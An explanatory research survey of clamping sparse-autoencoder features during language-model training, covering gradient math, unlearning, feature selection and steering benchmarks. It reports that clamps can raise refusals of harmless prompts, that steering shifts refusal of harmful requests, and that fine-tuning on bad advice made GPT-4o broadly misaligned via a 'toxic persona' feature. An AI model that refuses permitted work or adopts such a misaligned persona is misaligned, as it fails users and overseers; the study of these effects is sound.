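# Clamping Sparse Features During Language-Model Training, and How Timing and Duration Affect What Is Learned

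## What a feature clamp is, and why it might be used in training

Clamping a sparse feature during training means holding one component of a language model's internal activity at a chosen value while the model learns, then releasing it. The component, called a feature, often tracks a recognisable concept such as a landmark, a refusal or an error in computer code. Researchers first clamped features in trained models to find out what the features do. During training, a clamp is used instead to influence what the model learns. Because the weights adjust to the clamp, the model may differ, even after the clamp is removed, from one trained on the same data without it. The size of the difference could depend on when the clamp starts and how long it lasts.

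### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, usually thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, which creates a direct path from the first layer to the last (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). The vector at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

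The numbers in the residual stream are activations, which depend on the text and exist only while the model runs. The weights are the entries of the matrices that the layers use to turn one vector into another. They are the same for every text, and training is the process that changes them. At each training step, the model predicts the tokens of a small batch of text, a loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and an optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set, such as questions paired with good answers, to give the model a particular skill or manner.

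Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. A clamp works with LoRA or full fine-tuning because it acts on the activations and doesn't determine which weights are trained.

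### From an activation to features and back

A single entry of the residual stream seldom has a clear meaning, which is usually explained by two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that these directions need only be nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent many more concepts than its vectors have entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands or millions.

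The first half of an SAE, the encoder, measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder's vector for feature $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant, both learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the features:

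$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training the SAE means finding values that make a sum of two terms small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, with a weight set by the constant $\lambda$, so that most activations end up at exactly zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Other SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, or set a separate threshold for each feature.

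The decomposition is useful but incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever the SAE has no feature for. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

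### Clamping, adding and ablating

To clamp a feature is to fix its activation at a chosen value, the strength, whatever the model computed. A fuel gauge stuck at half behaves in this way: it shows half for a full tank and for an empty one. In practice the procedure has four steps. The encoder computes all the feature activations. The researcher's code overwrites one of them with the strength $c$. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the edited list, and the code adds the reconstruction error back, so that nothing the SAE failed to capture gets lost. The later layers then run on the edited vector. Since the decoder is a plain sum, every term except the edited one cancels, and the whole procedure comes down to

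$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Additive steering is simpler. It adds a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to the model's activation $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha v$. Every activation shifts by the same amount, so one that was higher along $v$ than another stays higher. The direction $v$ may be an SAE direction, but more often it is a steering vector, typically the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of text.

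Ablation removes a direction altogether. Ablating a sparse feature means clamping it at zero, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature was already inactive. For other directions, the usual method is projection, which subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction on every token.

If a feature has an activation of 6 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping it at 10 adds 4 units of the feature's direction to the first token and 10 to the second. Additive steering at strength 10 adds 10 units to both. Ablation subtracts 6 units from the first and leaves the second unchanged.

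### Clamps on a finished model

The best-known clamp dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they clamped it to ten times its highest recorded activation on every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put the clamped model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

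Clamping also worked on more technical features. Clamping a feature for code errors to a high value made the model invent an error message for a correct program. When the same feature was clamped to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range, but at about a hundred times the natural maximum the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

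Anthropic presented the clamp as a precise, surgical change, in contrast to a written instruction or fine-tuning. The clamp does alter the activations along just one direction, but its effects on behaviour can be much wider. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, refuse dangerous requests more often. They prompted it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, collected the features that were active when it refused, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently when amplified. The table gives their results at two strengths. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

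| Strength of the clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of harmless prompts were to be expected, but the model also unexpectedly lost general ability. It got more benchmark questions wrong, and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers. Clamping an unrelated feature, for Western philosophy, did comparable or greater damage, and refusal steering lowered the MMLU score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by about nine points. Milder clamps reduced scores less. When O'Brien and colleagues held two refusal features at 4, the success rate of one kind of automated attack dropped from 54 to 13 per cent, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose slightly. Their SAE was also small, with 24,576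 features, and a larger one might offer narrower features. Their clamp strengths are on a different scale from those in the Claude experiments, which are multiples of a maximum, so a 10 in one study does not correspond to a 10 in the other.

### The same intervention during training

Clamping a feature in a finished model doesn't change the weights, so the clamp has to stay on for as long as anyone wants its effect, and its drawbacks last as long. A clamp used during training is on while the optimiser updates the weights and off when people use the model, so any lasting effect, good or bad, must be in the weights.

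The two main uses change a feature in opposite directions, but both are meant to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait in its training data. Suppose a developer has a set of sound medical answers written in a fawning tone and wants the model to learn the medicine but not the flattery. The developer can ablate flattery during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the answers without it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does this. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes it, CAFT projects unwanted concept directions out of the residual stream during fine-tuning but not at deployment. The developer can instead raise flattery during fine-tuning. Since the intervention already supplies the tone of the training answers, there is less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the tone should disappear when the intervention is removed. Additive steering for this purpose is called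 preventative steering, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares to a vaccine. Both methods are meant to ensure that changing the weights to produce flattery does little to lower the loss, either because the direction is blocked or because the intervention already supplies it.

One reason to steer a model during training rather than afterwards is that it may preserve more of the model's capabilities. Anthropic reported that steering against a bad trait after training made its test models less capable, whereas steering towards the trait during training left their MMLU scores almost unchanged. However, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering during training also changes something MMLU does not measure, which is how readily a model refuses harmful requests. The size of this change depends on the trait.

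Two related methods also use SAE features to make lasting changes to a model's behaviour. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) describes Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which freezes the model and its SAE and trains a small adapter to adjust the features on each token. The adapter stays in place when the model is in use. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), which experiments on image classifiers, edits the final-layer weights directly without retraining, scaling each weight according to how much a chosen feature contributes to it. With a training-time clamp, by contrast, ordinary training still changes the model's weights, and no part of the clamp remains afterwards.

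Most of the evidence on training-time interventions comes from dense steering vectors rather than sparse features. Anthropic's persona vectors are differences in mean activation between answers that show a trait and answers that do not. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which examines how such defences affect learning, also uses mean activation differences. A difference of means captures every difference between two sets of text, so it may mix several concepts that an SAE would list separately. CAFT comes closer to using sparse features, because researchers can use an SAE to choose which directions to remove. No published experiment seems to have systematically varied when a sparse-feature clamp starts and ends.

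The dense results are still relevant to sparse features because the two interventions act on the same residual stream and are often equivalent. When a feature is inactive, $f_i(x)$ is zero, so clamping it to $c$ is exactly additive steering with $c$ times the feature's direction. A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so an upward clamp is equivalent to additive steering nearly everywhere. On tokens where the feature is already active, a clamp removes the variation in activation that additive steering would preserve, and it lowers any activation above $c$.

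The choice of direction also matters. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and built a steering vector for each from a few examples. Two of the vectors steered the model as well as the features did, and five produced nothing useful. The test favoured features because it included only cases in which they had already succeeded, and vectors built from more text might have done better. Features can also fail when they are poorly chosen. An earlier comparison on AxBench, a steering benchmark, ranked SAE features well below simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen brought them close to LoRA by using labelled data to select them, although plain prompting still did better. Results from dense vectors are therefore a safer guide to which way a feature clamp will shift behaviour than to the size of the shift or the strength needed to produce it.

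## What a clamp does to a single training step

During a training step, a clamp changes the activations that later layers receive in the forward pass and the gradients that reach earlier layers in the backward pass.

Take a model with 32 layers and a clamp at layer 15. The training code runs a batch of text through the first 15 layers, which gives one residual-stream vector $h$ for each token. An SAE with frozen weights computes $f(h)$, the activation of the chosen feature, and the code replaces $h$ with

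$$h' = h + (c - f(h))\,d$$

where $c$ is the strength and $d$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The remaining layers run on $h'$ to produce the predictions from which the code computes the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the input. At each point it calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number there rose slightly. Finally, the optimiser uses these gradients to update the trainable weights.

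The formula changes $h$ only by the difference between $c$ and $f(h)$, so it preserves the reconstruction error. This matters more in training than in a finished model. If the code passed on the reconstructed vector without the error, the weights would adapt to vectors missing that information, then receive complete vectors when the clamp was released. Keeping the error ensures that release removes only the clamp.

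### The gradient that reaches earlier layers

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$. Backpropagating to earlier layers requires the gradient with respect to $h$, which depends on how $h'$ changes with $h$.

Additive steering, $h' = h + \alpha v$, adds a constant, so any small change in $h$ produces the same change in $h'$ and the gradient passes back unchanged. Steering still affects what the model learns, because $g$ is different at the shifted point. *Shifting the Gradient* compares these steered gradients with the gradients produced when the model is prompted to show the unwanted trait.

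With a clamp, the result depends on whether the feature is active. If it is, then $f(h) = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the encoder direction. A small change $\delta$ in $h$ changes the activation by $w \cdot \delta$, and the clamp subtracts that amount of $d$. So $h'$ changes by $\delta - (w \cdot \delta)\,d$, and the gradient with respect to $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = g - (g \cdot d)\,w$$

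The clamp multiplies the gradient's component along $d$ by $1 - d \cdot w$, giving $(g \cdot d)(1 - d \cdot w)$. Here $d \cdot w$ is how much the feature's activation rises when one unit of $d$ is added to $h$. If $d \cdot w = 1$, the clamp removes exactly what was added, and earlier layers get no signal to write more or less of $d$.

If the feature is inactive, $f(h)$ is zero and stays zero under small changes in $h$, so the clamp just adds $c\,d$ and the gradient passes back unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a JumpReLU as giving zero below a learned threshold and leaving the value unchanged above it, so the same two cases hold for SAEs that use one. In both cases, the strength $c$ does not appear in the backward formula and affects the gradient only through $g$.

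For a feature that overlaps with no other, an SAE that reconstructs well should have $d \cdot w$ close to 1. Real features overlap, so $w$ has to tilt away from $d$ to keep the encoder from responding to a feature's neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between $d$ and $w$ in SAEs trained on text embeddings, with closer agreement for more isolated features. In language models, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found a mean of about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers, and much lower values on Llama 3.1 8B. The value of $d \cdot w$ also depends on the length of $w$. With a cosine of 0.8, an encoder vector of length 1.25 makes $d \cdot w$ exactly 1, while one of length 1 makes it 0.8 and lets a fifth of the gradient along $d$ through. The tilt also means that the clamp changes the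 gradient in directions other than $d$, because the part it subtracts lies along $w$.

Earlier layers can therefore cancel an upward clamp on some tokens but not others. If they learn to add $-c\,d$ on a token where the feature is inactive, the feature stays inactive and the clamp adds $c\,d$, so the two cancel. On a token where the feature is active and $d \cdot w = 1$, small changes along $d$ have no effect on $h'$. So an upward clamp also matches additive steering in the backward pass, but only where the feature is inactive.

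How often a feature is active depends on the text. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature that is active on only 0.007 per cent of tokens, or 7 in 100,000, so clamping and adding would be almost indistinguishable on ordinary text. Yet at the same strength, clamping produced more references to the tower than adding did, with no loss of fluency. Louapre suggests, as one explanation, that text about the tower already activates the feature, and adding to it then pushes it too high. In the AxBench comparison on Gemma models, adding did better than clamping, so neither method is clearly better. Similarly, if a developer clamps a flattery feature while training on flattering answers, the feature may already be active on many of the tokens that matter, and on those tokens the clamp will block gradients that additive steering would let through.

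### The same clamp, coded differently

Two programs can compute the same values in the forward pass but different gradients in the backward pass. The formula above assumes that the code differentiates through every part of the clamp. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces how features affect a model's output, instead applies a stop-gradient to the reconstruction error, so the backward pass treats the error as a constant. This keeps the gradient for each feature from cancelling out, but it disturbs the gradients going to earlier layers, so the method adds a pass-through gradient to restore them.

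A complete description of a training-time clamp must specify which terms the backward pass treats as constants. A clamp that copied only the stop-gradient would backpropagate error signals only through the SAE's active features, so earlier layers would get no signal about anything the SAE had failed to capture. Alternatively, the whole correction, $(c - f(h))\,d$, can be treated as a constant. The intervention then acts as a clamp in the forward pass and as additive steering in the backward pass, so earlier layers still receive a gradient along $d$ even where the feature is active.

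### An example in two dimensions

Let $d = (1, 0)$, $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = 0$, so that $d \cdot w = 1$. The first token has $h = (4, 2)$, so the feature's activation is $4 - 1 = 3$. The second has $h = (1, 4)$, which gives $w \cdot h = -1$, so the feature is inactive. The table compares the interventions at strength 5. For simplicity, the gradient is $g = (2, 1)$ everywhere, although in a real model $g$ would change with $h'$.

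| Intervention | First token: $h'$ | First token: gradient at $h$ | Second token: $h'$ | Second token: gradient at $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Adding $5d$ | (9, 2) | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Clamp at 5 | (6, 2) | (0, 2) | (6, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Clamp at 0 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Ablation by projection | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

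On the second token, clamping at 5 is the same as adding $5d$. On the first token, the clamp adds only $2d$ and blocks the gradient along $d$. It also raises the gradient's second entry from 1 to 2 because of the tilt in $w$. Raising the second entry of $h$ by one unit lowers the feature's activation by 0.5, so the clamp adds another $0.5d$, which raises the loss by a further $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

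Of the two kinds of ablation, clamping at zero removes less than projection. It leaves 1 unit along $d$ on the first token, because the encoder attributes only 3 of the 4 units to the feature, and it leaves the second token unchanged. Projection removes everything along $d$ from both tokens and blocks the gradient along $d$ on both. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), CAFT uses linear projection even for directions that come from an SAE. CAFT therefore intervenes more broadly than a sparse clamp at zero, since it also acts on tokens where the feature is inactive.

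Suppose the only trainable weights form a constant vector that an earlier layer adds to $h$, the batch is the first token alone, and the optimiser subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. One step moves $h$ from (4, 2) to (3.8, 1.9) with additive steering, and to (4, 1.8) with the clamp. After release, the model trained with steering writes slightly less of $d$ than before, while the model trained with the clamp writes the same amount. The clamp's result is exact only for plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately and carry momentum from earlier steps, so the weights can drift a little even in a blocked direction.

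### How later layers adapt

The layers after the clamp receive ordinary gradients, but those gradients depend on altered inputs. Over many steps, the layers adapt to activations that will no longer occur once the clamp is off.

Continuing with the first token, suppose a later layer computes $y = v \cdot h'$ with $v = (0.5, 1)$, the correct output is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. Without a clamp, the output is correct, since $0.5 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. With the feature clamped at 5, the input is (6, 2) and the output is 5, which is too high by 1. One training step with a learning rate of 0.025 changes $v$ to (0.35, 0.95), which brings the clamped output to exactly 4. If the clamp is then released, the input returns to (4, 2) and the output falls to 3.3, so the step that corrected the clamped output has introduced an error in the unclamped one. If the correct output had been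 5, the clamped output would have had no error and the step would not have changed $v$.

Raising a feature and removing it affect later layers differently. The update to a weight matrix is proportional to its input, so the matrix's response to $d$ changes in proportion to the amount of $d$ in that input. An upward clamp puts a large amount of $d$ into nearly every token, so the response can change quickly. Projection removes $d$ from the input, so the first matrix to receive that input keeps its old response to $d$. In the example, projection gives the input (0, 2), and the first entry of $v$ stays at 0.5 regardless of the error. This is only approximate in a real transformer, because the model rescales the vector before each layer uses it, and later layers can write along $d$ again.

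When an upward clamp is released, later layers stop receiving a nearly constant vector, $c\,d$, at almost every token. They may have come to rely on it much as they would on a fixed bias. If the clamp was instead a projection, releasing it introduces variation along $d$ that was absent throughout training, and later layers handle this variation largely with weights from before the fine-tuning. Only layers with trainable weights can adapt to the clamp, so if a developer puts LoRA matrices only in the layers up to the clamp, the later layers cannot adjust to it.

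There seem to be no published measurements of how far later layers adapt while a feature is clamped during training. Louapre suggested that, in finished models, other parts of the network might activate "suppressor" features to counteract steering, but did not test the idea. For instance, a steered model might produce a claim to be the Eiffel Tower, followed by a retraction. If such reactions exist, training under a clamp could strengthen them, and they might persist after the clamp is removed.

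### Layer, token positions and strength

A clamp alters the gradient reaching the layers up to it and the input to the layers after it, so an earlier clamp leaves more of the model to adapt to the changed activations. Researchers usually choose the layer for other reasons. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. Louapre also chose a middle layer, reasoning that early features tend to respond to particular input words and late features to the words about to be produced. For preventative steering, *Inoculation Adapters* used the layer that performed best in a steering test, such as layer 20 of 28 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best layer for steering a finished model may not be the best one to clamp during training, and these choices don't settle whether it is.

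Most studies intervene at every token position. Jørgensen and Hansen include even the marker that opens each text, and *Inoculation Adapters* adds its vector at all positions on every forward pass. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, but a clamp on the question still affects that loss, because later layers use the question's activations when they process the answer. Restricting the clamp to the answer leaves the question's activations intact and lets gradients flow back through them unaltered.

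Strength is the hardest setting to carry over from one experiment to another. Louapre's feature had a highest recorded activation of 4.77. Strengths below 5 had almost no effect, those above about 10 produced repetitive nonsense, and the best value was 8.5, roughly half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. The usable range also depended on the prompt. A strength of 8 worked for "Who are you?" and 11 produced gibberish, but a request for business ideas needed 11 before the tower appeared in the answer. Anthropic's demonstration had used ten times the feature's maximum, which would be nearly 48 here. Activation vectors also grow longer with depth in this model, so a fixed strength is a smaller disturbance in a later layer. For dense vectors, *Inoculation Adapters* tried multiples of 1 and 5 and kept 5. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested a range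 of coefficients because earlier work had identified that sensitivity to this setting could make results unreliable.

Clamping a feature to a value within its natural range may not visibly change the output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen 2.5 7B recognise medical emergencies that it had missed. They clamped 20 features associated with emergencies to the mean level seen when the model answered correctly, and then to twice that level. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 missed cases or disrupted any of the 65 correct ones. The SAE may be part of the reason, since about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token, which is far from sparse. In training, though, a clamp with no visible effect on the output would still alter the gradient wherever the feature was active, because it blocks the gradient through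 the feature whatever the value of $c$.

### Clamps that act only when a feature fires

An ordinary upward clamp forces the feature on everywhere. A conditional clamp acts only when the feature is already active:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (c - f(h))\,d & \text{if } f(h) > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A conditional clamp applies only where the feature already fires. The gradient there is the same as with an ordinary clamp, and elsewhere the training step proceeds as if there were no clamp. A clamp at zero is automatically conditional, because it changes nothing where the feature is already inactive. At any other strength, an ordinary clamp also turns the feature on where it was inactive, which acts like additive steering. The condition removes this part, which is nearly all of the clamp when the feature is rare.

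The rule comes from work on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) set biology features to a fixed negative value whenever they were active. One feature in Gemma 2B responded to text about evolution and natural selection. When it was clamped at zero, the model still assigned more than 99 per cent probability to the correct answer to a question about bacteria in bats. The answer began to shift at clamp values between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model assigned equally high probability to a wrong answer. Its scores on unrelated subjects did not fall even at −30.

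In these experiments, the encoder determines when the clamp acts, and the decoder direction determines what it does. To separate the two, Farrell and colleagues kept the trigger but replaced the decoder directions with random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, unlearning became much weaker, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, it worked about as well as before, which suggests that almost any large change to the activations at the right moment would have been enough. A clamp may therefore trigger at the right times without acting through the concept it is named after.

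Later work changed the condition to reduce side effects. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) raised the threshold slightly above zero. They also tried letting any of several biology features trigger a clamp on a different feature, one associated with refusal. On a set of hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent, accuracy fell from 58.6 to 29.9 per cent with the first method and to 27.2 per cent with the second. Accuracy on general questions fell from 57.1 per cent to 55.2 and 53.5 per cent, respectively.

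Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decide whether to clamp once per text instead of at each token. Their method measures the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires. If that share exceeds a threshold calibrated on harmless text, the method clamps all the chosen features on every token. Otherwise it clamps nothing. They report that this balances forgetting and general ability better than token-by-token clamping or the leading fine-tuning methods.

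All three studies apply their clamps to finished models, so using these clamps in training is an extrapolation. A conditional clamp would give later layers a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs, so releasing it might disrupt them less. A possible weakness is that other updates could happen to lower the feature's activation below the threshold, in which case the clamp stops acting on that token and the gradient along $d$ returns in full. Training does not push directly towards this, because the trigger is a step function that contributes nothing to the gradient. A strongly negative clamp makes the change at the threshold abrupt. At a strength of −20, the clamp moves the residual stream by about 20 units if the feature's activation is 0.01, but does not move it at all if the activation is zero.

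## Choosing a feature, and whether it keeps its meaning as the weights change

Before clamping flattery, a developer has to find a feature for it among thousands or millions of candidates. An SAE's features have no names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions for several open models.

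A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, which may not match the effect of steering with it. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make Gemma-2-9B answer in JSON, a structured data format, without asking for it. Steering with three features whose labels concerned JSON produced valid answers 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent of the time. Yet two features with labels unrelated to letter case made the model write in lower case in more than 91 per cent of answers.

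### Features that detect and features that cause

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this difference with two scores. For each feature, they first multiply its decoder direction by the model's output matrix, skipping the later layers, and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", raise the feature strongly, and measure how likely the listed tokens become:

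$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. One early feature responded to the word "primary", but steering with it only made the model repeat "school". Steering with a later feature for hair, which had an output score of 0.81, produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features in the middle layers, where researchers often place clamps, scored low on both. That may partly reflect how the scores are measured, since a trait such as flattery doesn't have to favour any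 particular 20 tokens.

A more general test is to clamp each candidate and compare the model's predictions with and without the clamp. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency rises most from neutral prompts to task prompts. It then clamps each one and discards those that barely change the next-token probabilities. This finds features that have some effect, but a person or a judge model still has to read the answers to identify it. The clamp strength needed also varies with depth. At layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46 per cent of features needed more than the largest strength tested, compared with 2.7 per cent at layer 20.

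A feature's effect can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at a strength of 1,000, about two-thirds of the typical length of the activation vector, reduced the rate to zero, although it should have stayed high if the label described the feature's effect. At 500, the model answered as a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The change of voice was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a disclaimer feature produced fluent answers from a collective "we".

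It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent case, but the model's answers were already breaking down at the strengths that changed its voice. A developer can still guard against the problem by steering the starting model at the strength planned for training and reading its answers.

### Choosing by gradient

Steering with every candidate requires a separate run for each feature, whereas a gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation vector. Raising feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes $m$ by about

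$$\varepsilon\, (g \cdot d_i)$$

One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and its dot product with each feature's decoder direction estimates the effect of clamping that feature, which is enough to rank all the features. The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with clamp strength, so it can fail at the large strengths that clamps often need.

The main evidence for using gradients comes from a study that builds new directions instead of ranking SAE features. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) start from pairs of possible next words in the same context, such as "she" and "he". One method averages the difference in activations between the two words, and another averages the difference in the gradients they produce. Across 15 tasks and ten models, activation differences were best at detecting a concept, while gradients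 were best at changing the model's behaviour. Features chosen from pretrained SAEs were far less effective for intervention than the gradient methods.

The tasks mostly concerned narrow contrasts, such as gender, nationality and pronouns, so the result may not hold for a trait that appears throughout an answer. Gradients are also worth considering for a training-time clamp because the optimiser follows them. A large gradient along a feature's direction on the fine-tuning data indicates that training is pushing the model to use that feature more or less, which makes the feature a natural candidate for clamping. However, Drechsel and Herbold intervened only on finished models.

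### Sparse features against simple vectors

Because good features are hard to choose, a developer might prefer a steering vector computed from examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with LoRA and prompting, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of two layers per model. A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. SAE features averaged 0.165, mean-difference vectors 0.239, LoRA 0.615 and prompting 0.894.

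Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE features with labelled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. They attributed the SAEs' poor results at least partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without filtering out features whose output scores were below 0.1. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

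| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they compare their filtered scores with scores from the original test. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filtered score was 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and only 1.2 times as high at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the gain may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average also leaves out any concept whose feature fails the filter, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. This omission matters to a developer who needs to clamp a specific concept, such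 as flattery, and cannot switch to an easier one.

Jørgensen and Hansen, whose features came close to LoRA on Gemma-2-9B, blame the labels. For their own labels, they use the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange. They measure how well each feature's activity predicts each tag and keep the 50 best matches. They also applied a loose output-score filter, but removing it made little difference. This result is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are a poor guide to which features will steer well. Perhaps activations are informative when the labels come from good data. However, keeping only the best matches again favours concepts that the SAE represents well, and the method failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

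Xie's results are also mixed. A mean-difference vector produced valid JSON in 97.6 per cent of answers, more than double the rate for the best SAE feature, but SAE features did better on mathematical reasoning. The replies to AxBench show that some SAE features steer much better than the original test implied, but an SAE may still lack a good feature for the concept a developer has in mind.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

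Sometimes a developer does not know which concept to look for. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to find out what such training changes inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,000 answers that gave bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and this also made it broadly misaligned.

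The SAE had 2.1 million features and came from the model's middle layer. Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. The ten features that produced the most misalignment included a "toxic persona" feature, for toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and several for sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

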